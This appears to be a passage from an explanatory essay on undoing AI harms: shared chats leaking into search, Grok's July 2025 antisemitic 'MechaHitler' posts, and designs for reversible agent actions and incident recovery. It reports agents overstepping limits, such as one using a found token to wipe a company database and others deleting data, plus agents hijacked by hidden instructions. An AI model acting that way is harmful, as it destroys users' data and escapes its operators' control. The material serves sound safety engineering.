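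After the fix, WIRED found that Bing was still showing about 612 results for the same search. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported on Monday afternoon that Google also still listed artifacts, the documents and small apps that people make with Claude. A user has to withdraw an artifact separately from the chat that produced it.

The chats appeared in Google's search results partly because two instructions conflicted. A robots.txt file lists addresses that crawlers, the programs that read pages for search engines, should not open. A noindex instruction is meant to keep a page out of search results, but a crawler has to open the page to read it. If a site uses both on the same page, the crawler doesn't open the page and never reads the noindex instruction. Google can still find the address through a link on another site and list it without having read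 the page.

Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* (2026) found both a robots.txt block and a noindex instruction on Claude's share pages on July 27. WIRED had found no noindex tag in a sample of pages. The two findings may be compatible, because Search Engine Journal found the instruction in a header, which the server sends along with the page, and couldn't establish whether Anthropic had added it only that weekend. WIRED used a Wayback Machine copy of the robots.txt file to date the block to September 2025 or earlier.

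Anthropic said that a shared chat becomes searchable only after someone posts the link where a search engine can find it. Google responded in MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* that publishers fully control whether search engines index their pages. Both statements can be true, because users or their friends posted the links, but a noindex instruction that Google could read would still have kept the chats out of the results.

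Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* now advises users to turn off the link first and then use Google's tool for outdated content. Turning off the link takes effect immediately, and the order matters because Google rejects the request while the page still opens. Anthropic also warns that turning off a link can't remove screenshots, archives or copies that other people have made. The company could have turned off every shared link itself that weekend, but this would have broken links that people had published deliberately. Sending a notice to everyone with a shared chat would have been much less disruptive.

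### Grok's posts of July 2025

Grok's antisemitic posts should have been easy to clean up. They were on Grok's own X account, so nobody had to trace them, and xAI could delete them without asking another company.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's account of the cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code outside the model restored a set of old instructions, and the update was live for 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions piece by piece and blamed three passages, which directed Grok to be blunt and not worry about offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these passages led Grok to copy the views of whatever thread it was in, including hateful ones.

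This explains Grok's replies in threads that were already hateful. It is a weaker explanation for the Nazi references Grok sometimes made unprompted, which Engadget also reported. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to another change. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had edited Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

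On July 8 Grok replied to a troll account that used a Jewish surname and had insulted children killed in a Texas flood. Grok claimed that people with such surnames keep turning up in extreme left-wing activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". After naming Hitler, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

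The 16 hours ended at about 6 p.m. Eastern time. Around then, according to Czopek, Grok's account called the posts an error by an earlier version and condemned Nazism. An hour later the account announced that xAI was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts". Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) attributes that statement to the company. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been too compliant with users. The apology and the full explanation followed late on Friday, July 11.

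This was fast for a takedown, but people had already taken screenshots. Czopek worked from screenshots of deleted posts, and Rolling Stone, The New York Times and others quoted the posts in articles that xAI did not control. The wording quoted above comes from those copies.

Screenshots are weak evidence on their own because they are easy to fake. These screenshots of Grok's posts are credible because several newsrooms reported matching posts and xAI apologised for them. Research data may not replace what was deleted. *@GrokSet* (2026) contains 182,707 public threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025, with about 1.1 million posts. If it collected the July threads after xAI's deletions, the worst posts would be missing and only other people's replies to them would remain. xAI could have settled any doubt about particular screenshots by publishing a list of the posts it deleted.

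In 2016, users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler, and the company withdrew it and apologised. Nine years later, Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) retold the episode as the precedent for Grok's.

### How the deleted label came back

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. Within days, some users who asked for its surname got the answer "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), in *15th July 2025*, xAI explained that the model has no surname, so it searched the web for one and found a viral meme about the earlier posts.

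The new model could do this without the deleted posts because jokes and news reports about them were enough. Grok's own account had added to that material. Engadget quotes a reply, written after the fix, in which the account called MechaHitler "a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated". A search for the chatbot's name would return many pages containing both "Grok" and "MechaHitler". *When Generated Information Returns* traced invented details along a similar route in controlled experiments, whereas this happened on a product with millions of users.

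xAI couldn't delete the meme, so it changed the instructions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes the new line, which tells Grok to answer from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The same line was meant to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own.

This explanation of the cause is xAI's own, but it fits how a chatbot with web search works. After an incident, any provider could check for the same problem by asking the repaired model about itself and the incident, with web search switched on, and seeing whether it repeats the falsehood as fact. Staff would have to repeat the test for some weeks, because coverage grows after the deletion. Changing the model's instructions also protects only the provider's own chatbot. If a model had accused a real person of a crime, a competitor's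 chatbot could find the same articles and repeat the accusation.

### The odds of removing every copy

Suppose an investigator finds 500 copies of a picture and has a 99 percent chance of getting each one removed. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is

P(no copy survives) = pᴺ = 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.7 percent. On average, five copies would be left. The table gives the chance for other numbers of copies and other rates of success.

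| Copies | 90% removed on average | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | Practically zero | 0.7% | 61% |

The investigator would need a success rate of about 99.86 percent per copy to have an even chance of removing all 500. Real rates are lower. Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline achieved 94 percent in 2025, and at that rate the chance of removing all copies would be only about 5 percent even if there were just 50 independent ones.

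Copies are rarely independent, though, which can make removal easier. The Wayback Machine held more than 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, and they all became unavailable together. If five hosts hold the 500 copies, and each has a 90 percent chance of removing everything it holds, the chance of complete removal is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. So the number of holders matters more than the number of copies. If even one holder is a site that ignores every request, or a stranger with a screenshot, the chance of complete removal is zero.

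The formula also covers only the copies the investigator has found. A company could state how many copies it found, how many it removed, who refused to remove theirs and when it last searched, instead of saying that it has removed "all copies".

A surviving copy also does more harm in some places than in others. Every future employer could see the first result in a search for the woman's name, while a file on a stranger's disk might never be opened again. With limited time, she would usually do best to start with search results and large public sites, even if another order would remove more copies.

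### Erasure and the public record

People harmed by an output usually want it removed, and in many cases this is compatible with the public's interest in knowing what a company's model did. A written record of the date, request, product and number of images is enough to document that an image generator produced fake nudes, without keeping the images themselves. A court that needs to identify a picture can use a perceptual hash. The Internet Archive's separate procedure for intimate images makes sense for the same reason.

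Grok's posts are different because their wording is the evidence. Without them, the public would have had only the company's statement that its chatbot had posted something "inappropriate". Senators asked xAI in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, whether its tests before the July release had shown any signs of the problem. They also asked what had happened to the safeguards xAI promised in May, after Grok questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. Their questions depended on records other people had kept of both episodes. Archived pages also preserved OpenAI's earlier assurance about shared links and showed how long Anthropic's robots.txt block had been in place.

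The Wayback Machine's exclusion rules depend on who controlled a page rather than whom it harms. A company that controlled the account behind a post qualifies to request its exclusion, while a person named in the post usually has no claim. If a Grok post had libelled a teacher, xAI could request its exclusion for any reason, but the teacher would probably have to persuade xAI to make the request. The Archive reviews requests individually, so its staff can still refuse a company that is trying to hide its own failure or make an exception for the teacher. They would decide more consistently if the form required requesters to state whom the page harms.

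Shared chats are harder to sort because one collection can contain both material that people have a strong claim to erase and evidence worth keeping. Digital Digging found a chat in which a person in an Arabic-speaking country criticized the president and could be identified, which gives that person a strong claim to erasure. It also found one in which a self-described lawyer for an energy company asked how to pay an Amazonian community as little as possible for its land. The indexed Grok chats included a recipe for an illegal drug and a detailed plan for assassinating Musk, both of which broke xAI's own rules. Nolan mentions a Claude chat, labelled as shared by Anthropic, in which the model wrote explicit content that the company's policy forbids. Excluding every address from search results at once protects the dissident but also removes evidence about the models.

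The same conflict arises in EU data protection law, which gives people a right to be forgotten but makes exceptions for freedom of expression and archiving in the public interest. A workable compromise for chatbot logs would be to remove public access immediately and let an independent archive keep a restricted copy, which vetted researchers could search for model failures. ShareChat shows that researchers can learn a good deal from conversations without names. However, the people in it had no say, and a restricted archive could at least honour their later requests.

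In April, Lozo (2026) reported in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's* that major news organisations had begun to stop the Wayback Machine from saving their pages, to keep AI companies from training on them. Most people know what Grok posted from news articles. If a newspaper blocks the archive and later changes or deletes its article, readers will have no earlier version to compare.

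## Making an agent's actions reversible before it acts

Web archives save public pages automatically, but a file that an agent overwrites is lost unless somebody kept a copy. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair an astronomy software library and catalogue its image files. Six of the files were deliberately broken for testing and had to stay that way. The agent ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, and the program replaced all six with valid images. The agent later made new broken files, which the library correctly rejected, but the task failed because their contents didn't match the originals. Copies made just before the program ran would have let the agent restore the original files.

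All three of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration depend on preparation like this. Besides saving the earlier state, the operator has to make sure the agent has the authority to restore it. If an agent can remove a colleague's access to a folder but only an administrator can grant it, the agent can't undo a mistaken removal, even with a perfect record of the old permissions. The agent also has to work on a draft or private copy until somebody checks the result, so that no outsider acts on a mistake.

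A more capable model still needs these preparations. Zhai, Li and Wang argue in *Revisable by Design* (2026) that no planner, however good, can unsend a delivered email. How hard it is to change course depends on what the agent's tools have already done. They recommend adding cancellation functions to those tools, making actions reversible by default, and leaving irreversible steps until late in a task.

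Better models make fewer mistakes, but long tasks still give them many chances to make one. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1 percent chance of an error, about 40 percent of runs will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort agent actions into five classes, R0 to R4, so that software can check, before an agent acts, whether anyone could undo the action.

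| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Reserving a room that the agent can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
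| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing somebody's access rights | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Sending confidential data to an outsider | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An action with several effects belongs to the least reversible class that applies. If a tool saves a file and emails it to a customer, the email puts the whole action in R4. The software also treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4.

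An action's class can depend on the setting as well as the tool. An operator can move a file edit into R1 by arranging a backup, but the software must confirm the backup before each edit. If the backup fails, the edit returns to its original class. A disclosure stays in R4 even if the data is backed up.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By their count, 115 (57 percent) of the 203 tools that change something are irreversible, and only 31 (15 percent) are exactly restorable. These figures count tools, not how often agents use them.

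The labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance, and the check on them was weak. One reviewer, Sufi himself, rated 148 of the tools, approving AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of them. He agreed with the registry on 75 tools, rated 67 as less reversible than the registry did, and rated six as more reversible. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry placed in R1, but he put only two tools in that class. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count every outsider who might notice a change. A reviewer who does will find few actions exactly restorable. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy, partly because the review wasn't independent.

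An operator would therefore do better to work out which class each action belongs to on its own system than to copy the labels. The existing alternative is also limited, because tool makers can mark a tool as read-only or destructive but can't mark an action as one that someone can offset at a known cost. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their classes, 118 of 481 comparable tools got a different class from the one in the registry. For 20 tools, an agent relying on the marks would have acted without asking, even though the registry required approval.

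### Checkpoints and version history

The most direct way to make an agent's actions reversible is to save a checkpoint, a copy of the system at a chosen moment. Version history works similarly, except that the software saves old versions automatically, but it fails if the agent can delete the history. In one of the test tasks from Zhuang and colleagues, an agent must remove leaked passwords from a code repository's history and recover coworkers' lost work, which survives only in that history. If the agent purges the history before recovering the work, the work is lost permanently.

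At each step, AgentRewind saves the files in the agent's workspace together with the agent's context, meaning the instructions, messages and results it is working from. It stores the file versions outside the workspace. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores both the files and the context to that point and adds the note, so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

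Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After a failed submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had missed. A run ended in failure when the agent missed the same requirement five times in a row. The table gives the average share of tasks completed over three runs.

| What happens after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
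|---|---|---|
| The agent continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| The agent starts again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| The agent continues, and a second model screens every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| The agent can rewind to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The researchers built the tasks themselves and included many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, which favours a system with checkpoints. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 78.7 to 83.1 percent, or about four more tasks. Starting again lowered it to 70.8 percent.

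A more direct test of recovery took 50 runs that had already failed and gave the agent another chance from the same point. It completed 30 percent of the tasks with rewinding and 8 percent without. In all of these tests, an automatic checker told the agent that something was wrong. Ordinary use may not include such a checker, and an agent that doesn't know it has made a mistake has no reason to rewind.

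Restoring only part of a checkpoint can be worse than restoring nothing. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2 percent of the tasks with no rewinding, but only 43.9 percent when the software rewound the context and left the files as they were, because the agent was working from a record that no longer matched the files. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9 percent. An operator who restores a backup should therefore also reset the agent or tell it what changed.

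A checkpoint covers only what the software saved. AgentRewind restores the workspace but can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. A restored agent may also have no record of an email it sent after the checkpoint and could send it again. *Always-On Agents* describes research on attacks that exploit this weakness to make an agent repeat an outside action or regain a permission that should have lapsed. The remedy is to log outside actions somewhere the rewind doesn't reach and have the agent check that log before it acts.

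How far back an agent goes also matters, since every discarded step is wasted work. Zhai and colleagues studied users who change their instructions halfway through a task. Their method returns to just before the earliest hard-to-undo step that conflicts with the new instructions. In tests with the model DeepSeek-V3, it did about as well as starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. The tools in these tests were simulated, so cancelling a booking always worked as designed.

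### Transactions that commit or abort

A transaction groups several steps and, by a rule fixed in advance, either keeps all of their effects (a commit) or reverses all of them (an abort). A checkpoint alone does not specify who decides whether to use it.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built such a system for agents that repair cloud services. Before a repair, the software records the current state. The agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the software compares the severity of the problem before and after. It calculates severity as

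μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service guarantees, L is the amount of lost capacity, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts. The software commits if severity is no higher than before and aborts otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, severity starts at 15, rises to 24 when the agent shuts a service down, and reaches 30 when it installs a faulty version. The software aborts and returns the service to 15. A good repair may also raise severity for a while, for instance from 15 to 22, before bringing it down to 11.

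To abort, the software works backwards through a list of the agent's actions and restores the part of the system that each one changed. This works only if every action can be undone, so the software refuses actions that can't be or replaces them with recoverable versions. If the agent tries to delete a file, for example, the software moves the file to a backup store instead. The software also lets only one agent make changes at a time, which prevents an abort from erasing another agent's work.

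With OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark, while the best competing agent solved six. Chen and colleagues then tested STRATUS with parts removed. It solved two problems when limited to one attempt at each, and only three when it could retry but not undo its changes, apparently because each new attempt started from the damage left by the last. The full system took about 14 minutes per problem, compared with under four for the competitor.

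Undo made no difference on a second benchmark, ITBench, where STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems with or without it. In eight of the 18, restarting the failed components was enough to clear the alerts, so the agent rarely needed to try anything destructive. Both benchmarks are small, but together they suggest that undo helps most when failed attempts leave damage.

The guarantee that severity never ends up above its starting level doesn't apply during a transaction, so a customer who visits while severity stands at 30 still gets an error page. The severity score can also miss harm that triggers no alert. For example, if an agent deleted some customer records while fixing an outage, severity could fall and the software would commit the deletion.

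### Sagas and the hotel booking

A transaction needs one system that controls every step, but an agent booking a trip has no such system. Different parties control the hotel booking, the card payment and the guest's mailbox, and none of them will wait for the agent to finish the other steps.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a solution for long-running database work in 1987, which they called a saga. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt it to AI agents. Each step T takes effect immediately, but the designer pairs it in advance with a compensating action C. If step 4 fails, the sequence becomes

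T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, a refund may need the booking reference, so the agent should issue the refund before cancelling the booking.

In a hypothetical example, a hotel's agent reserves a room, charges the guest €300 and emails a confirmation. It then tries to assign a room number, but the only room left is closed for repairs.

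| Compensating action, in the order it runs | What it restores | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Email the guest a correction | The guest's knowledge, if they read it | The first email, and anything the guest did because of it, such as buying a train ticket |
| Refund the €300 | The money, once the bank processes it | Days without the money, two entries on the card statement, and any fee or exchange-rate loss |
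| Cancel the reservation | The entry in the booking system | Customers the hotel turned away while the room appeared taken |

Even if all three compensations succeed, the guest may still be left with a useless train ticket. Running them in strict reverse order also means the correction email goes out before the refund has gone through, so the email shouldn't say the money is already back.

Researchers disagree about how to classify the email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any message intended for outsiders in R4. The disagreement partly reflects two kinds of harm. A correction can offset a wrong check-in date, but it can't undo the disclosure of another guest's address to a stranger.

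Reordering the steps would avoid most of the damage. The agent could reserve the room, place a temporary hold on the card, assign the room number, and only then charge the card and send the confirmation email. If the assignment fails, the agent releases the hold and the reservation, and the guest never receives a false confirmation.

Compensation also depends on knowing what happened. *UndoBench* (2026) describes a payment that succeeds but whose reply is lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. The agent may then charge the guest twice if it retries, or skip the refund if it assumes the payment failed. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique reference, so the agent can check its status with the payment service and the service can reject duplicates. *UndoBench* tests agents on 36 business workflows and 36 such faults, and scores recovery separately from the ability to do the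 task when nothing goes wrong.

Chang and Geng's experiments give little evidence about compensation. They gave four scheduling problems to Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 and compared the plans with their system's approach. In one problem, friends are travelling to a wedding when an accident near the airport triples driving times at 1 p.m. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver set off for the airport at about 1 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of its past actions like this could also cancel the wrong booking, which is a reason to keep the record outside the model.

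But Chang and Geng present these as case studies and report no success rates. They state that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, yet they also describe o1's plan as feasible. The paper uses travel bookings to illustrate the design, but none of its four test problems required cancelling a real reservation or refunding a payment.

### How rare rollback is

*Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works (6 percent), while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 127 with updating it. Even fewer can reverse an outside effect such as a payment. The survey covers only a selection of the research, and commercial products may do better or worse.

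None of the 27 works reported how often recovery succeeds, how much it loses or what it costs. AgentRewind, published two months later, gives a recovery rate, but only for files in a test environment. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review from November, found that the evidence for practices such as STRATUS's rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. To find out whether an agent's undo works, operators will have to test it on a copy of their own system.

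### Asking first or waiting

If nobody can undo a step, the remaining protection is to stop the agent before it acts. The simplest way is an approval prompt, which requires a person to confirm the step.

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often people would have to answer approval requests by replaying recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two public benchmarks. In 1,209 ordinary runs, their software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run and once in every five tool calls. A company running 1,000 such tasks a day would get about 1,570 requests, which would take nearly nine hours to answer at 20 seconds each. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

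The five classes didn't reduce this burden. A much simpler rule, requiring approval before any action that changes data, would have produced 1,895 prompts. The classes did better against attacks. In 29 runs, hidden instructions had hijacked the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. Their software would have stopped that action in all 29, compared with 18 for the simple rule. It would have caught the other 11 because it treated visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data. Requiring approval only for high-severity actions would have cut the prompts to 1,087 but stopped the harmful action in only nine of the 29 runs.

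Backing up files before changing them would have removed only one of the 1,904 prompts, because only one of the ordinary actions was a file change that met the conditions for a private backup. Backups can make an agent's file edits safer, but they won't remove many prompts if the agent mostly handles bookings, payments and messages.

The replay can't show whether people would have answered the approval prompts sensibly. Someone who sees hundreds of harmless requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Prompts are therefore more useful when the operator reserves them for R3 and R4 and sets a spending limit for R2, as Waghmare and Sufi's suggested rules allow.

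Software can also refuse a step by itself, but that has a measurable cost. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that looks for a way to undo each action before it runs. It relies on a hand-written list of which tools reverse which others. Each undo step gets a score from 0 to 1, and the whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

score = min(φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ)

An exact reversal scores close to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an effect on outsiders scores 0. The gate blocks anything below 0.80, so it would block a booking if, for example, the cancellation scored 0.75 because of the fee.

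Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The score rose from 0.35 to 0.46 for the small model Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, but fell from 0.38 to 0.17 for the stronger Qwen3.5-27B on shop tasks. The gate may help a weak agent by blocking its mistakes, but with a stronger agent it more often blocks a correct action that the customer wanted. These scores measure task completion, not how much harm the gate prevented.

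Zhuang and colleagues found a similar drawback when a second model screened every action, which cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 62 to 34 percent. The screening model was small, and the software blocked an action whenever it couldn't parse the model's answer, so the drop might be smaller with a better screener.

A delay window is less disruptive than a refusal. The software holds an email or a post for a fixed time before releasing it, and until then the operator can cancel it as easily as a draft. Suppose people notice half of an agent's mistakes within *m* minutes, and half of the remaining ones in each further *m* minutes. A delay of *t* minutes then catches this share:

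Share caught = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

If *m* is 30 minutes, a ten-minute delay catches 21 percent of the mistakes and a one-hour delay catches 75 percent. Waghmare and Sufi's format lets an operator record how long an action stays undoable, but their replay doesn't estimate the harm from waiting, which varies by message. An hour's delay hardly matters for a newsletter but makes a password-reset email useless. The delay also achieves nothing if nobody checks the queue, so the operator needs to assign someone to review it or run an automatic test on each message before releasing it.

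## Restoring what an agent has damaged

If nobody stops an agent before it does damage, its operator has to repair a system that other people may still be using. A hurried repair can destroy more than the agent did, for example if restoring last night's backup erases the orders customers placed this morning. The sequence of steps below reduces that risk.

1. Revoke the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give it access to other systems.
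2. Stop automatic jobs that touch the damaged data, such as synchronisation, scheduled emails and the deletion of old backups.
3. Find the last good state, which is the newest copy from before the agent's first harmful action.
4. Restore that copy somewhere separate and leave the damaged system as it is for now.
5. Merge in the legitimate work that people have done since.
6. Repair the agent's memory so that it doesn't act on what it stored during the incident.
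7. Deal with effects outside the system, such as emails and payments.

### From the first alarm to a restored copy

An agent's credentials still work after its chat window is closed. In April 2026 an agent used a token it had found in a file on the user's computer to wipe the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to the customer's whole account at Railway, which hosted the database. An operator who revokes only the credentials set up for the task would miss a token like this one, so the operator has to revoke every credential the agent could read.

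The agent that caused the damage shouldn't repair it. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. A developer lost an entire profile directory this way when a model trying to undo an error mistook the directory for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

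Automatic jobs can spread the damage or destroy the data needed to repair it. For example, if a company keeps seven daily backups and deletes the oldest each night, damage that goes unnoticed for a week will be in every remaining backup. Some hosts also keep deleted data for only a limited time. Railway now keeps a deleted volume (a virtual disk) for 48 hours, so the responder needs to know on the first day when that period ends.

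To find the last good state, the responder has to read the agent's log back to the first harmful action, which may be much earlier than the one somebody noticed. The responder then asks the hosting company what copies it has, because it may hold some that customers can't see or don't know about. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, destroyed a database with years of course data after the engineer Alexey Grigorev made a setup mistake on a new laptop. Support staff at AWS, Amazon's hosting business, helped him get the data back. In another case, reported by Futurism, a man whose wife's photos had disappeared learned from Apple's support line that iCloud could return to an earlier backup point.

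A hosting provider can't always restore deleted data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer posting as docrocket-mad asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. According to the reply marked as the solution, Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume. This customer's volume was intact, but a command inside the database had deleted the tables, and there were no backups. The post doesn't mention an AI agent, though an agent could run the same command.

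The customer had done one thing right by copying the database's files before restarting anything. This left a chance of rebuilding the tables from the log in which the database records its changes. Waghmare and Sufi found that, on a smaller scale, restarting a web browser can also lose recoverable data. They typed text into a plain form, closed the tab without saving, and tried several ways of getting the text back. In Chromium and Firefox, reopening the closed tab recovered all of it, while restarting the browser recovered nothing. In Safari, even reopening the tab failed. A responder should therefore copy the remaining data and try the least disruptive recovery method before restarting anything.

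Restoring a backup to a separate copy of the system preserves the damaged one, which still contains people's recent work and evidence of what the agent did. This may take extra effort. Railway's documentation, for example, said customers could restore a backup only into the same project and environment it came from. A restored copy can also bring back passwords and permissions revoked since the backup, including the agent's own, so these need to be revoked again before the copy goes live.

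### How an exact restoration can erase good work

Restoring a saved copy of a file also removes whatever colleagues have added since it was saved. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four small text files and three methods of recovery. One method always restores the saved copy. Another restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person.

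The third method is a three-way merge. The software compares the saved original with the agent's version to find what the agent changed, then compares the agent's version with the current file to find what people changed afterwards. If the two sets of changes don't overlap, it reverses the agent's changes and keeps the later ones.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
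|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Somebody edits another paragraph | Later work erased | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Somebody edits the same line | Later work erased | Left for a person | Left for a person |

All four files gave the same result in every cell, giving 36 observations. In the other 12, the backup was unavailable and the software withheld the agent's edit, as it should. Restoring the saved copy erased the later work in all eight cases that had any. The four files differed only in their characters and line endings, so the test shows how the methods behave but doesn't measure how often real recoveries go wrong.

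The researchers also tested undo commands in Git, the version-control software most programmers use, and in SQLite, a small database program. A common way to undo the latest commit (a set of saved changes) in Git is to move the project back one step. If a colleague has made a commit since the agent's, that command removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place. In the tests, the colleague's file was still on the disk but no longer part of the project's current history.

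Git's undo was also incomplete when the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work. It returned the files to their earlier state but did not restore the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. A programmer who then committed the files again would record an ordinary change, and the history would no longer show that the two lines had been joined.

An agent created a table in SQLite, and undoing this meant deleting the table. If the table numbered its rows automatically, the deletion left behind an empty internal table, which is probably harmless. The deletion did serious damage if somebody had since added a row to the table, because it erased that row too. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared it with the starting state would have passed. The person checking a repair has to confirm separately that the agent's change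 is gone and that everyone else's work is still there.

A conditional reversal avoids much of this trouble in a database. If an agent has changed a price from €40 to €4, the repair command sets it back to €40 only if it is still €4. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this restored the damaged value and left edits to other rows alone, but did nothing when somebody had already changed the same row.

When later work depends on the agent's mistake, a person has to decide what to do. For example, if a customer has ordered ten items at the mistaken price of €4, the merge can keep the order but can't determine which price to honour. Waghmare and Sufi ran the agent's and the colleague's edits one after the other and didn't test edits that arrive during the recovery, so the operator would do well to make the system read-only while the merge runs.

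### Rolling back what the agent remembers

An agent with lasting memory may have stored the false belief that led to the damage, or a note that the task went well. If the operator restores only the data, the agent could cause the same damage again.

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, built a version history for long-term memory. Each time the agent stores something, the software saves a copy of the whole memory and a short description of what changed. A user can then ask in ordinary words to undo, for instance, the update about a move to New York. The software searches the descriptions once by shared words and once by meaning, and combines the two rankings:

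Score = 1/(60 + rank by words) + 1/(60 + rank by meaning)

A version that ranks second in both searches scores 0.0323, while one that ranks first in one and tenth in the other scores 0.0307, so the formula gives higher scores to versions on which the searches agree. Another model can then reorder the best candidates. The software restores the top-ranked version and deletes every more recent one.

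The deletion is risky because the software often picks the wrong version. In tests on very long conversations, its first choice was right 20.5 percent of the time, and its top five choices included the right version 38.9 percent of the time. For a second benchmark, the paper gives two different figures for how often the first choice was right, 33 percent and 39 percent.

These tests were harder than most real incidents, because the requests couldn't mention dates or version numbers. An operator who has the agent's log knows when the trouble began and can give ChronoMem the exact version to restore. Copying the whole memory first is still sensible.

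Restoring the memory works better than telling the agent to ignore part of it. Su and colleagues let agents read entire conversations, then asked them to answer questions as if the later parts had never happened. They scored the answers by how much they overlapped with the correct ones.

| How the agent was asked to go back | Score with Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| An instruction, with its memory unchanged | 2.3% |
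| The same kind of instruction, with the full conversation | 19.3% |
| A search for relevant memories | 28.9% |
| A restored earlier memory | 36.1% |

The restored memory also scored higher than the alternatives with two other small models. Larger models may be better at setting information aside when told to, but the researchers didn't test any. Even the best score is low, perhaps because the software often restored the wrong version.

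ChronoMem also has the problem that Waghmare and Sufi found with files. It can't merge versions, so rolling back to Monday erases a customer's new address along with Tuesday's false belief. Someone has to compare the two versions and re-enter the useful facts. If the agent also uses a separate search index, ChronoMem tries to update the index after the rollback but doesn't guarantee it. Before giving the agent new credentials, the operator can check whether the false belief remains by asking the agent about the incident while it has no tools.

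### What people recovered after real incidents

| Incident | What disappeared | How fast | What came back, and from where |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Records on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Seconds, by the agent's account | The data, through a rollback |
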